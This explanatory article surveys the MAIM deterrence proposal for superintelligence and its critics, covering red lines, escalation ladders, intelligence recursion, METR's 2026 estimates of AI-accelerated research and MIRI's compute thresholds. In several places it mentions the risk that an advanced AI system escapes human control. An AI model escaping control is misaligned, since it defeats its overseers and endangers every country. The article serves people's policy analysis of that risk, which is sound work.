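# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: The Changes AI Safety Researchers Have Proposed

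## The 2025 proposal and the researchers who answered it

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of deterrence between states that compete to build advanced AI. According to the theory, each state holds back from a race to superintelligence because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They define superintelligence (ASI) as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data.

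The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. The likeness is loose, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja liken this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

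Besides deterrence, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy calls for states to keep AI chips and the files that make up a trained model away from terrorists, and to strengthen their own economies and armed forces with AI. AI safety researchers had few objections to either aim and argued instead about deterrence.

### Why a rival's superintelligence threatens other states

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that if one state is about to build a superintelligence well before anyone else, other states have reason to stop the project, whether or not the builder could control the system. If the builder keeps control, it will have AI scientists and engineers more capable than humans and can design new weapons faster than other states can counter them. It might even find a way to disable their nuclear forces. If it loses control, the system endangers every country, including the builder's allies.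 Promises do not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that Russia would not be reassured if the United States promised to use its superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

This argument works even for people who disagree about how hard advanced AI is to control, but it depends on a large gap opening between the leader and everyone else. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that one would in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They observed that the United States led from 2022 to 2025 while China stayed only about six months behind. They argued that China could also stay close by stealing American models, and that a state could protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep a credible threat of retaliation. A defender of the proposal, commenting beneath their essay, agreed that the gap is what matters but replied that a small gap in time could still become a large gap in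 capability.

This could happen through what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors, without human researchers. They ask the reader to imagine a single AI that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human pace, and whose owner then makes 10,000 copies. Together the copies would do the work of a million researchers, though progress would not rise in proportion, since experiments also need computing time. They settle for a much smaller figure, noting that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

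Suppose a state with a six-month lead begins a recursion and moves at ten times the old pace. When the follower reaches the leader's starting point half a year later, the leader has made another five years of progress, measured at the old rate. The follower can then start its own recursion and remain six months behind on the calendar, but the gap in capability is now ten times what it was. This assumes that the faster pace lasts. If the recursion levelled off early, the follower would soon close most of the gap.

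Humans would have the least oversight of what their systems were building during a recursion, so it raises the danger of losing control as well as that of domination. For both reasons, Hendrycks and colleagues offer it as their main example of a red line, a limit that triggers a response when crossed.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses in an escalation ladder, from mild to severe. Espionage comes before any attack, because a state first has to learn what its rival is building. The lowest rung is covert sabotage, which the victim may not notice or be able to trace. Overt cyberattacks come next, followed by kinetic attacks, meaning physical strikes on data centres. At the top, the threatening state widens the conflict to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call an act meant to disable a project a maiming attack. They say they are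 not urging states to carry out such attacks, and they hope that a credible threat will make them unnecessary.

In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, David Abecassis argues that an escalation ladder gives the rival a chance to back down at each rung. He says it also lets a state that is unsure of its own methods find out whether milder ones are enough before trying harsher ones. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state can use an early, limited attack to show a rival that it has crossed a line when diplomacy has failed to do so.

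Sabotaging an AI project makes it likely to fail, which is deterrence by denial. The top rung, an attack on other assets, instead aims to leave the rival worse off even if its project succeeds, which is deterrence by punishment. Abecassis considers punishment much more dangerous and suspects that MAIM would end up relying on it.

### Keeping the standoff stable

States would probably spy on and interfere with each other's AI projects even without a theory about it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore spend much of their effort on measures to keep the interference from escalating.

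They ask states not to fortify their data centres. A bunker looks defensive to the state that builds it, but if it withstands the milder attacks on the escalation ladder, a frightened rival has only the more severe ones left. The construction may look like preparation for a bid for dominance, too. They also propose putting large data centres in remote places, much as the superpowers put missile silos far from their main cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

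Both sides need to know the escalation ladder in advance, or one may mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also need to tell destabilising projects from ordinary ones, or they may attack a site that merely runs consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, so it need not rely on spies alone. AI systems could assist with these inspections, and might confirm what a site is doing without revealing its secrets to a rival's experts.

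Hendrycks and Khoja say that the simplest version of MAIM needs no new treaty, while the more stable versions include verification and enforcement. The stable versions demand a lot, because each state must leave some of its most valuable industry open to attack by its main rival and trust the rival to do the same. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, notes that the Cold War powers took some steps of this kind, but that other states and armed groups have hidden or hardened their military sites or placed them among civilians.

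Hendrycks and colleagues considered a moratorium on AI development and rejected it, along with a hands-off policy and a race for monopoly. A moratorium would typically take effect when AI reached some hazardous capability, such as advanced hacking, but armed forces want those capabilities. Without a reliable way to check compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue itself. Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty without force behind it would not last.

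This objection is to a voluntary halt and does not rule out an enforced one. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the tools of the standoff, including verification, as groundwork for agreements that states could enforce. The standoff was not meant to last for decades either. Hendrycks and Khoja speak of holding off destabilising ASI projects for "some years", until states can move to a regime that they can verify better. The standoff would therefore not have to last as long as nuclear deterrence has, but the proposal needs a way to end it.

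### The respondents

Nearly all the researchers who answered the proposal share its authors' fear that a race to superintelligence could end in war, domination by one state or loss of human control. But they doubt the standoff would hold as described, and they look for limits on AI work that rivals could recognise earlier or check more easily.

Discussion began on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, in a thread dated 5 March 2025. Commenters largely accepted the problem the proposal described but doubted its solution. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, published his essay the same month. He thought the plan "highly not crazy" if its assumptions held, but emphasized how many there were. Each state has to believe that some other major power takes superintelligence seriously, that this power will escalate to stop a rival, and that the escalation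 will either work or end in total war. He noted that North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to prevent it.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to an essay by Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The essay builds on a commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with a long history in nuclear strategy. Wildeford and Delaney found that most of the features that make nuclear deterrence work were missing or doubtful in MAIM. They also described the opposite course, in which the United States shields its AI projects, conceals their progress and threatens massive retaliation against any attack on them. They called this risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff without clear limits.

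Abecassis published on 11 April, in a MIRI series whose pieces represent only their authors' views. He tested the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence, and his main recommendation was to move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. He did not object in principle to threatening force. His essay opens with a 2023 article in which MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. Abecassis thought sabotage was more likely to delay a determined rival than to stop it.

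In May, MIRI's Technical Governance Team put MAIM into a wider setting. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda of about 400 questions, described four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI:

- a light-touch approach much like the present one;
- an American national project to reach superintelligence first;
- a "Threat of Sabotage", in which fear of interference keeps AI development slow everywhere;
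- an internationally agreed halt, which they favour.

MAIM is one version of the Threat of Sabotage, a situation the researchers accepted may arise by default. They roughly rated the Threat of Sabotage as having a high risk of war, a medium risk of losing control of AI and a low risk of misuse, and rated the agreed halt low on all three. They also raised a problem that better deterrence would not solve. Two states could credibly promise not to seek dominance over each other and still race to build superintelligence for profit, with the same danger that neither could control what it built.

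*Against racing to AGI*, published in July 2025, was more sympathetic. It favours cooperation and deterrence over a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human ability across the board. It argues that a race makes each side speed up, whereas mutual deterrence makes both slow down. It also warns that if better surveillance and security made covert sabotage and cyberattacks useless, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

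In their September reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that many of these complaints apply to any race for superintelligence. They said poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards rash attacks with or without MAIM, and that their measures were meant to reduce that risk. This answers critics who compare MAIM with a peaceful world, but it is less effective against researchers who compare it with an agreed halt. In November, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI set out a detailed version of such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They conceded that the political will for it did not yet exist.

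### A forecast or a recommendation?

Some of the disagreement comes from two claims that are easy to confuse. The descriptive claim is that states will threaten or sabotage rival projects, and that the threat will slow AI development. The normative claim is that states ought to preserve this situation and make it more stable. Hendrycks and colleagues made both. In their paper they described MAIM as the position the leading AI powers are already in, while in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* they wrote, a little more cautiously, that they expect it to become "the default regime".

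Mowshowitz separated the two claims in his March essay and found the forecast stranger, since states have often failed to act against much plainer threats. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurred the claims, and they examined only the forecast. The defender who commented on their essay conceded that this "could have been clearer". In the commenter's reading, the descriptive claim is about present conditions, in which frontier AI needs vast, concentrated computing sites that states can watch and cripple. The normative claim is that states should keep their projects vulnerable even after technology lets them hide or protect them.

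The fullest treatment is Delaney's own later review, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which appeared after the September reply and by December 2025. For simplicity he casts the United States as the leader and China as the state that sabotages. He then breaks the forecast into three steps and gives each a probability, on the assumption that the earlier steps hold:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
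|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | about 70% |
| China then mounts attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplied together, these figures come to about 25%. They are one researcher's judgement, and a delay of only six months would count as success. Delaney thinks that whether a standoff would last for years, as the proposal intends, depends mainly on whether each side can verify what the other is doing.

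A person can accept the forecast of sabotage but reject the recommended standoff. Someone who expects Chinese sabotage and wants the United States to win the race will favour protected data centres and a firm promise of retaliation, while someone who wants the standoff will favour remote sites and oppose security so tight that rivals see nothing. Delaney traces the choice to deeper disagreements about how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without a long slowdown, and how much is lost if the United States and China share the future. He does not settle these disagreements, but he names some work worth doing on any of these views, including research on verification, so that states could enforce a pause if they came to want one.

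## Seven conditions for deterrence, and the comparison with nuclear weapons

Whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation, it depends on threats that deter a government from doing something it wants to do. Strategists have studied such threats since the start of the nuclear age, and critics used their work to test the proposal. David Abecassis applied general conditions for deterrence, while Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney asked whether AI shares the features that make nuclear deterrence work. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that nuclear deterrence is the wrong standard for judging MAIM.

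### Abecassis's checklist

Abecassis's essay for MIRI defines deterrence as attaching penalties to an action to make it less attractive. The deterrer draws a red line and threatens to respond if the other side crosses it. The threat is credible if the other side believes the deterrer has the means to carry it out and the will to do so despite the losses it would suffer.

Abecassis draws on *Understanding Deterrence* (2018), a survey of the field by the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr. Mazarr finds three main factors in whether deterrence succeeds: how strongly the aggressor wants to act, how clearly the defender explains what it forbids and how it will respond, and whether the aggressor believes the defender is able and willing to follow through. The aggressor's beliefs matter more than the actual balance of forces. Japan, though weaker, attacked the United States in 1941 because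 its leaders thought they faced ruin otherwise.

Most of Mazarr's examples are invasions, which are much easier to detect than AI progress. Abecassis expands the three factors into seven conditions. Two of the additions are that a rival cannot take the forbidden action without crossing the red line, and that the deterrer can tell when the rival has crossed it.

He illustrates the framework with US efforts to deter China from invading Taiwan. Under its policy of "strategic ambiguity", the United States does not say exactly how it would respond. The implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack, and the threat includes military intervention and severe economic penalties. The Taiwan column below extends his example to all seven conditions, and the last column gives his verdict on MAIM.

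| Condition | Taiwan | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| The act requires crossing the red line | China cannot invade without starting a large-scale attack | Doubtful: a rival can approach fully automated AI research in small steps |
| The deterrer can monitor the line | An invasion fleet is hard to hide | Not met: even developers struggle to predict what their models will be able to do |
| The deterrer can communicate the line | Both sides understand it, though the American response is left vague | Not met: the proposal does not define a "destabilizing" project precisely |
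| The deterrer's capability is credible | Beijing must believe that American forces could intervene effectively | Doubtful: sabotage would probably delay a project rather than stop it |
| The deterrer's will is credible | Beijing must believe that Washington would accept the costs of a war | Uncertain: open attacks are risky, though an escalation ladder may help show resolve |
| The threat outweighs the gain | War and sanctions must cost Beijing more than Taiwan is worth to it | Doubtful: a delay is a small price for a chance at world dominance |
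| The deterred side responds to costs and benefits | China's leaders must weigh these costs before acting | Uncertain: leaders may fear losing their investment, or fear falling behind even more |

Abecassis concludes that MAIM is unlikely to be effective or stable, although he agrees that states will not sit idle while a rival builds superintelligence. He considers its main flaw to be the lack of a clear red line that states can monitor. Without one, a state does not know when to carry out its threat, and its rival does not know what to avoid.

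Deterrence can work even when a case only partly meets the seven conditions. The United States is vague about how it would respond to an attack on Taiwan, and China can put pressure on the island without invading. China still has not invaded, though nobody can be sure that the American threat is the reason. Lawrence Freedman argues in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* (2021) that deterrence works best when states have established clear red lines over time and linked them to vital interests, and that it works less well with each added uncertainty. With MAIM, nearly all the conditions are in doubt at once, and states have had no time to establish red lines.

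### From denial to punishment

Arming a country to resist an invasion is deterrence by denial, while threatening sanctions or nuclear escalation is deterrence by punishment. Mazarr reports that most classic studies describe denial as more reliable. Troops in an invader's path show that the defender values the territory, whereas an aggressor may expect the defender not to carry out a punishment that would also endanger the defender.

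Abecassis gives two reasons why states that begin with sabotage, a form of denial, would end up relying on punishment.

Sabotage that only delays a project may not discourage a government that hopes for permanent security or fears subjugation. To outweigh those stakes, the threat would have to include harm beyond the project, which is at the top of the escalation ladder.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection by the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, who argue that a state which halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If so, it may as well continue and risk sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest tying threats to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion. A state that avoided those methods could keep the rest of its AI industry, so it would lose much less by holding back than by being attacked. But this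 works only if the state can tell what would provoke an attack.

The other reason is that states cannot see enough of each other's AI projects. Abecassis finds it circular to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, because a state needs the inspections to identify the dangerous project it is threatening to attack. It would instead have to threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI. Abecassis calls this a kind of blackmail that states have reason to resist, and says that any information gained this way would need careful checking.

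Mazarr distinguishes deterrence, which prevents an act, from compellence, which forces one. A state that makes its rival open its data centres is using compellence.

But denial does not have to be complete. Mazarr notes that American forces in Europe during the Cold War could not have stopped a full Soviet attack, but they ruled out a quick, easy victory and made American nuclear escalation more likely. Similarly, sabotage that delayed a rival by a year and cost it many billions of dollars might dissuade it even if the project could eventually recover. But the example also supports Abecassis, since the partial defence worked in large part because of the nuclear threat behind it. If partial sabotage deterred in the same way, MAIM would still rest on the danger of a wider war.

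### Seven features of nuclear deterrence

The proposal itself makes the comparison with nuclear weapons, in its name and in a diagram of the two standoffs where a bid for AI dominance takes the place of a nuclear first strike. Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that they think make nuclear deterrence work, and judged that AI lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
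|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A launch is unmistakable | Missing: AI advances gradually, with no single step like a launch |
| Visible attack | The victim sees missiles coming in time to respond | Missing: a state may hide its work, or its rival may misjudge how dangerous the work is |
| Clear attribution | The victim knows who launched | Missing: AI could imitate another country's methods or attack without a clear operator |
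| Retaliatory force survives | Enough weapons survive to hit back | Uncertain: nobody knows whether an AI attack could disable the means to respond |
| Retaliation succeeds | The attacker cannot intercept the response | Uncertain: a state can rebuild, move or bury its data centres |
| Weapons stay under control | They do not launch themselves | Uncertain: an advanced AI system might escape control |
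| Shared understanding | Both sides know all of this | Missing: states do not yet act on the logic of MAIM |

The comparison with nuclear weapons changes partway through. For red lines and visibility, it treats a rival's project to build superintelligence as the equivalent of a missile launch, but for attribution and survival, the equivalent is an attack carried out with AI. The defender of the proposal who commented on the essay noticed this and pointed out that MAIM concerns AI projects that rivals can sabotage, not attacks by AI systems, and that sabotaging one state's project would not generally prevent that state from sabotaging another's. These points answer the objections about attribution and survival but have no bearing on those about red lines and visibility.

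### Preemption instead of retaliation

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied more generally that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation, so a state does not need forces that could survive a first strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that attribution is unnecessary too, because a builder who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter who would carry it out. They add that mutual assured destruction has worked despite strains on its assumptions. The reply did not change their position, since the original paper had already described "preventive sabotage" and the article in TIME had used the phrase "preemptive sabotage".

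Their preferred comparison, with American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, fits better, since the aim in both cases is to stop a project before it succeeds. But Wildeford and Delaney noted that for countries outside the recognised nuclear powers, building a bomb is itself the red line, and that this line is also fairly clear and visible. The Iranian case therefore doesn't answer the questions they raised about AI. It also pits a strong state against a much weaker one, whereas the United States and China can do each other enormous damage. MAIM does not require a state to threaten retaliation, but a state that sabotages a rival's AI project has to accept the risk that the rival will retaliate.

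The reply refutes the objections about attribution and a surviving retaliatory force as Wildeford and Delaney stated them. Delaney's later review omits both from its reasons to doubt that China would sabotage American AI or that the United States would back down. It still lists the objections that red lines are unclear, attacks may fail and threats may not be believed.

Attribution still matters because an attack cannot serve as a warning if the rival mistakes it for a technical fault. Hendrycks and Khoja count on an early attack as a signal, but Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some attacks partly because the unpredictability of training runs would hide them, and hidden attacks are harder to punish. The victim might also blame the wrong country. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

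*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay written after the September reply, describes another version of the survival problem. In it, Mazarr recalls an argument he had made with his RAND colleagues that a state which reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent its rival from attacking. So the rival's means of sabotage have to remain effective until it decides to use them, and any doubt about this is a reason to strike early.

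The objections about red lines, visibility and the effectiveness of attacks do not depend on retaliation. Preemption makes visibility more important, because a state has to judge how dangerous a project is before it succeeds instead of responding to an attack it has already suffered. Jason Ross Arnold made this case a month before the reply, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Arnold accepted that MAIM does not rest on retaliation but still thought poor visibility was its critical weakness. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or it might miss a new model design that gave China a decisive lead.

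Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, which concedes that the problem is real. The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay agreed that limited visibility and doubts about whether attacks would work make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. The commenter thought neither problem was pressing while AI companies had terrible security and there were few frontier data centres, but that states would eventually have to deal with both.

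The remaining two features are less of a problem for the proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that states might lose control of AI, and treat this as a reason for rivals to intervene. On shared understanding, Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

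The preemption reply hardly affects Abecassis's checklist, because none of his conditions requires a state to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja mainly answer him by arguing that a recursion would last long enough for others to disrupt it and that a red line need not be precise.

### The value of being able to wait

Giving up retaliation has a cost, because a secure retaliatory force lets a state wait. The game-theory paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows this with a simple model. Suppose that a nuclear first strike costs *I* to mount and destroys the enemy's arsenal with probability *p*. The attacker gains *V* if the strike succeeds and suffers damage *D* if it fails. If a state loses nothing by waiting, a strike is worthwhile only when *V* is greater than

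(*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*

If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile for any gain above about 12. At a 10% chance, the gain would have to exceed 910. As the enemy's arsenal becomes more secure, *p* approaches zero and the required gain grows without limit. Each side can then wait, even during a crisis.

In the model, a race to human-level AI lacks this safeguard. The follower is completely dominated if the leader succeeds and keeps control of its system, and shares in the disaster if the leader loses control. Waiting is dangerous in both cases, so the follower has a reason to act before it is sure.

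For this reason Mazarr says that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". In his account, nuclear peace held because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM relies on a first strike to keep the peace. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its own so that no attack could cripple them. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want projects to remain vulnerable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by Frelinger and Mazarr's former co-author Mueller (2026), also draws on the Cold War and seeks to prevent conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

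Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no state suddenly gains an overwhelming lead. A fast recursion would undermine the plan, unless the state that fell behind could still rely on its nuclear weapons. Delaney presents the argument that it could, because nuclear command systems can be cut off from outside networks and an attempt to disable a whole arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. He does not endorse every argument he collects, and he still thinks it more likely than not that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States monopolized superintelligence. If the argument is right, a state that feared domination could wait longer before sabotaging a rival. But nuclear weapons would not protect it from a rival's AI that had escaped control, so a state that mainly feared such an accident would still have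 reason to act early.

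## Where to draw the red line

Hendrycks and colleagues' main example of a red line is an intelligence recursion. Soon after their paper appeared, Hendrycks described this in a social media post, which Abecassis quotes, as thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expected it to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja later distinguished a recursion from the AI-assisted research that companies already do, in which people direct the work. Rivals would sabotage a recursion and leave AI-assisted research alone. The line is therefore useful only if a government can tell from abroad when AI-assisted research has become a recursion.

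### Objections to a line at full automation

Abecassis thinks the line comes too late. A state that deploys AI systems capable of a recursion may be close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival can effectively resist. Its systems might be writing ordinary software one month and building a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal soon afterwards. A state's breakout time is the time it needs to get from permitted activity to a dangerous capability. If that is only days or weeks, rivals have to detect the change and respond faster than governments usually can.

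Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. Delaney also thinks that range is plausible, and that China would probably notice the early stages. But a state would use up those months quickly. Its spies have to detect the recursion, and its analysts have to persuade its leaders. If the leaders then follow the escalation ladder, they have to wait after each mild attack to see whether it worked, while the rival's research runs at many times its old speed.

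The line is also vulnerable to salami slicing, in which a state approaches a forbidden outcome in steps that are each too small to justify a response. Abecassis expects AI's help to AI researchers to grow smoothly, with no obvious moment to object. Delaney argues that the United States could likewise enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually, without any jump that would prompt China to act.

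Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes its own work in a way that fits this picture. *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages. Staff first wrote all the code themselves, then copied snippets from chatbots, then let agents edit whole files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In a future stage, "closing the loop", they would build and train models themselves. Each stage so far made ordinary commercial sense, and none would have looked like an act of aggression.

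A state could instead draw the line earlier, at the capabilities that would make a recursion possible. Abecassis sees several problems with this. General models improve at many things at once, so a company that trains a better programming assistant also gets a better AI researcher, even if that wasn't its goal. A line around research ability would have to cover most frontier development, which conflicts with the proposal's aim of letting states keep the benefits of AI progress. Developers also struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, such as how well it will find software vulnerabilities.

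A model's abilities also keep growing after the main training run. Developers refine the model with further training, known as post-training, and connect it to software that helps it work through long tasks. An inspector who tested a model during development could therefore miss abilities gained later. Foreign governments face all these problems at a distance, and have to guess from stolen documents and conversations what the developers believe.

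### The line in late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were doing enough AI research for researchers to test these objections. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks between August and October studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

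*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the lower figure may be because Anthropic understated its earlier scores or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

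Suppose China had threatened in 2025 to sabotage any American company that crossed the red line, and a Chinese analyst had to decide when Anthropic had crossed it. The answer would depend on the exact wording of the threat.

If the line was fully automated research, Anthropic was not known to have crossed it by early December 2026. Anthropic said that agents that build and train models by themselves did not yet exist, though its agents could already delegate hours of work to other agents. No particular amount of delegated work marks the start of a recursion.

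The analyst might instead have looked for a doubling in the pace of research. That figure came up as early as November 2025, in a discussion started by the LessWrong user wunan. Heavy users of an Anthropic model had reported working a median of two times faster. One commenter did not believe it, saying that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. An analyst with only the public report would have concluded that Anthropic was below the line, while one with a stolen copy of the private report would have found that the company itself was unsure.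 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic then gave the analyst another date on 10 November, when it said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on the observed effects of current ones. Its policy allows either basis.

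A company can reasonably act on a forecast when the forecast leads it to take more precautions. A state that attacked because of a forecast would be relying on the kind of prediction that Abecassis says developers find hard to make. It would also have many targets, because the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, according to a 2026 statement signed by AI company employees and reprinted by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

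The analyst could thus have defended a date in July, two dates in November, or none. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the argument in an earlier Anthropic report for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A red line at full automation has the same gap.

The evidence was also hard to obtain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at publicly released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. The acceleration became clear only with data on models that Anthropic had not released. METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. So evidence that shows a rival how close a company is to the line may also help the rival reach it. Kinniment,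 Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

Some of the evidence supports Hendrycks and Khoja. The pace had been rising for about a year when METR published its estimate, and people were still directing the research. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. If he is right, the approach to a recursion will have lasted about two years. Rivals would have had time to react, but they would not have agreed on the point at which to do so.

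### Earlier lines at chips and data centres

Abecassis prefers to draw the line earlier, at chipmaking or large concentrations of chips, which are steps a state must take long before its AI can automate research. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. A state could set such a limit in numbers and watch for violations, and a rival could not train a frontier model by current methods without crossing it. Deterrence would then prevent advanced AI development altogether instead of interrupting it partway through.

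He acknowledges that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. That also makes the threat harder to enforce. Under Hendrycks and Khoja's line, a state could give up the recursion and keep the rest of its AI industry. An early line would be clearer, but the state would also have to give up new frontier models, including those it wanted for medicine or business, so the threat would need to be more severe to outweigh the loss.

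How early the line falls also determines breakout time. Scher and colleagues estimated that breakout would take a decade or more if the world dismantled its existing AI chips and the factories that supply them. They rejected this option, accepting a shorter breakout time so that people could keep using today's AI systems. They acknowledge that even their milder plan has large drawbacks, since it would forgo useful AI capabilities, end the American lead and hurt industry and financial markets.

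### The thresholds in MIRI's model agreement

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 draws an early line by limiting training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban post-training (further training of existing models) above 10²³ FLOP. Developers could keep more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or the equivalent in other chips, only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

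The chip limit and the compute limits are connected. An H100 can in theory perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, and a training run might achieve half of that, or 10¹⁵. Sixteen chips would then perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. There are about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds in 730 days, so over that time they would perform

1.6 × 10¹⁶ × 6.3 × 10⁷ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

An unregistered cluster of the largest permitted size would therefore need two years to reach the banned level. The same arithmetic gives the other times in this table.

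| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7 days | Up to 3 hours |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 7 days to 2 years | 3 hours to 12 days |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than 73 days | More than 28 hours |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years | More than 12 days |

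MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains these choices. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late. Developers can calculate training compute before a run begins, so they are unlikely to cross a compute limit by accident. Outsiders can check compute by monitoring chips, and it roughly tracks capability as long as methods stay the same.

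The MIRI team sets the limit low because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. Scaling laws describe how a model's ability to predict text improves with training compute. But they don't show when a model will gain a particular dangerous ability, and they hold only if algorithms and data do not improve. The team compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake.

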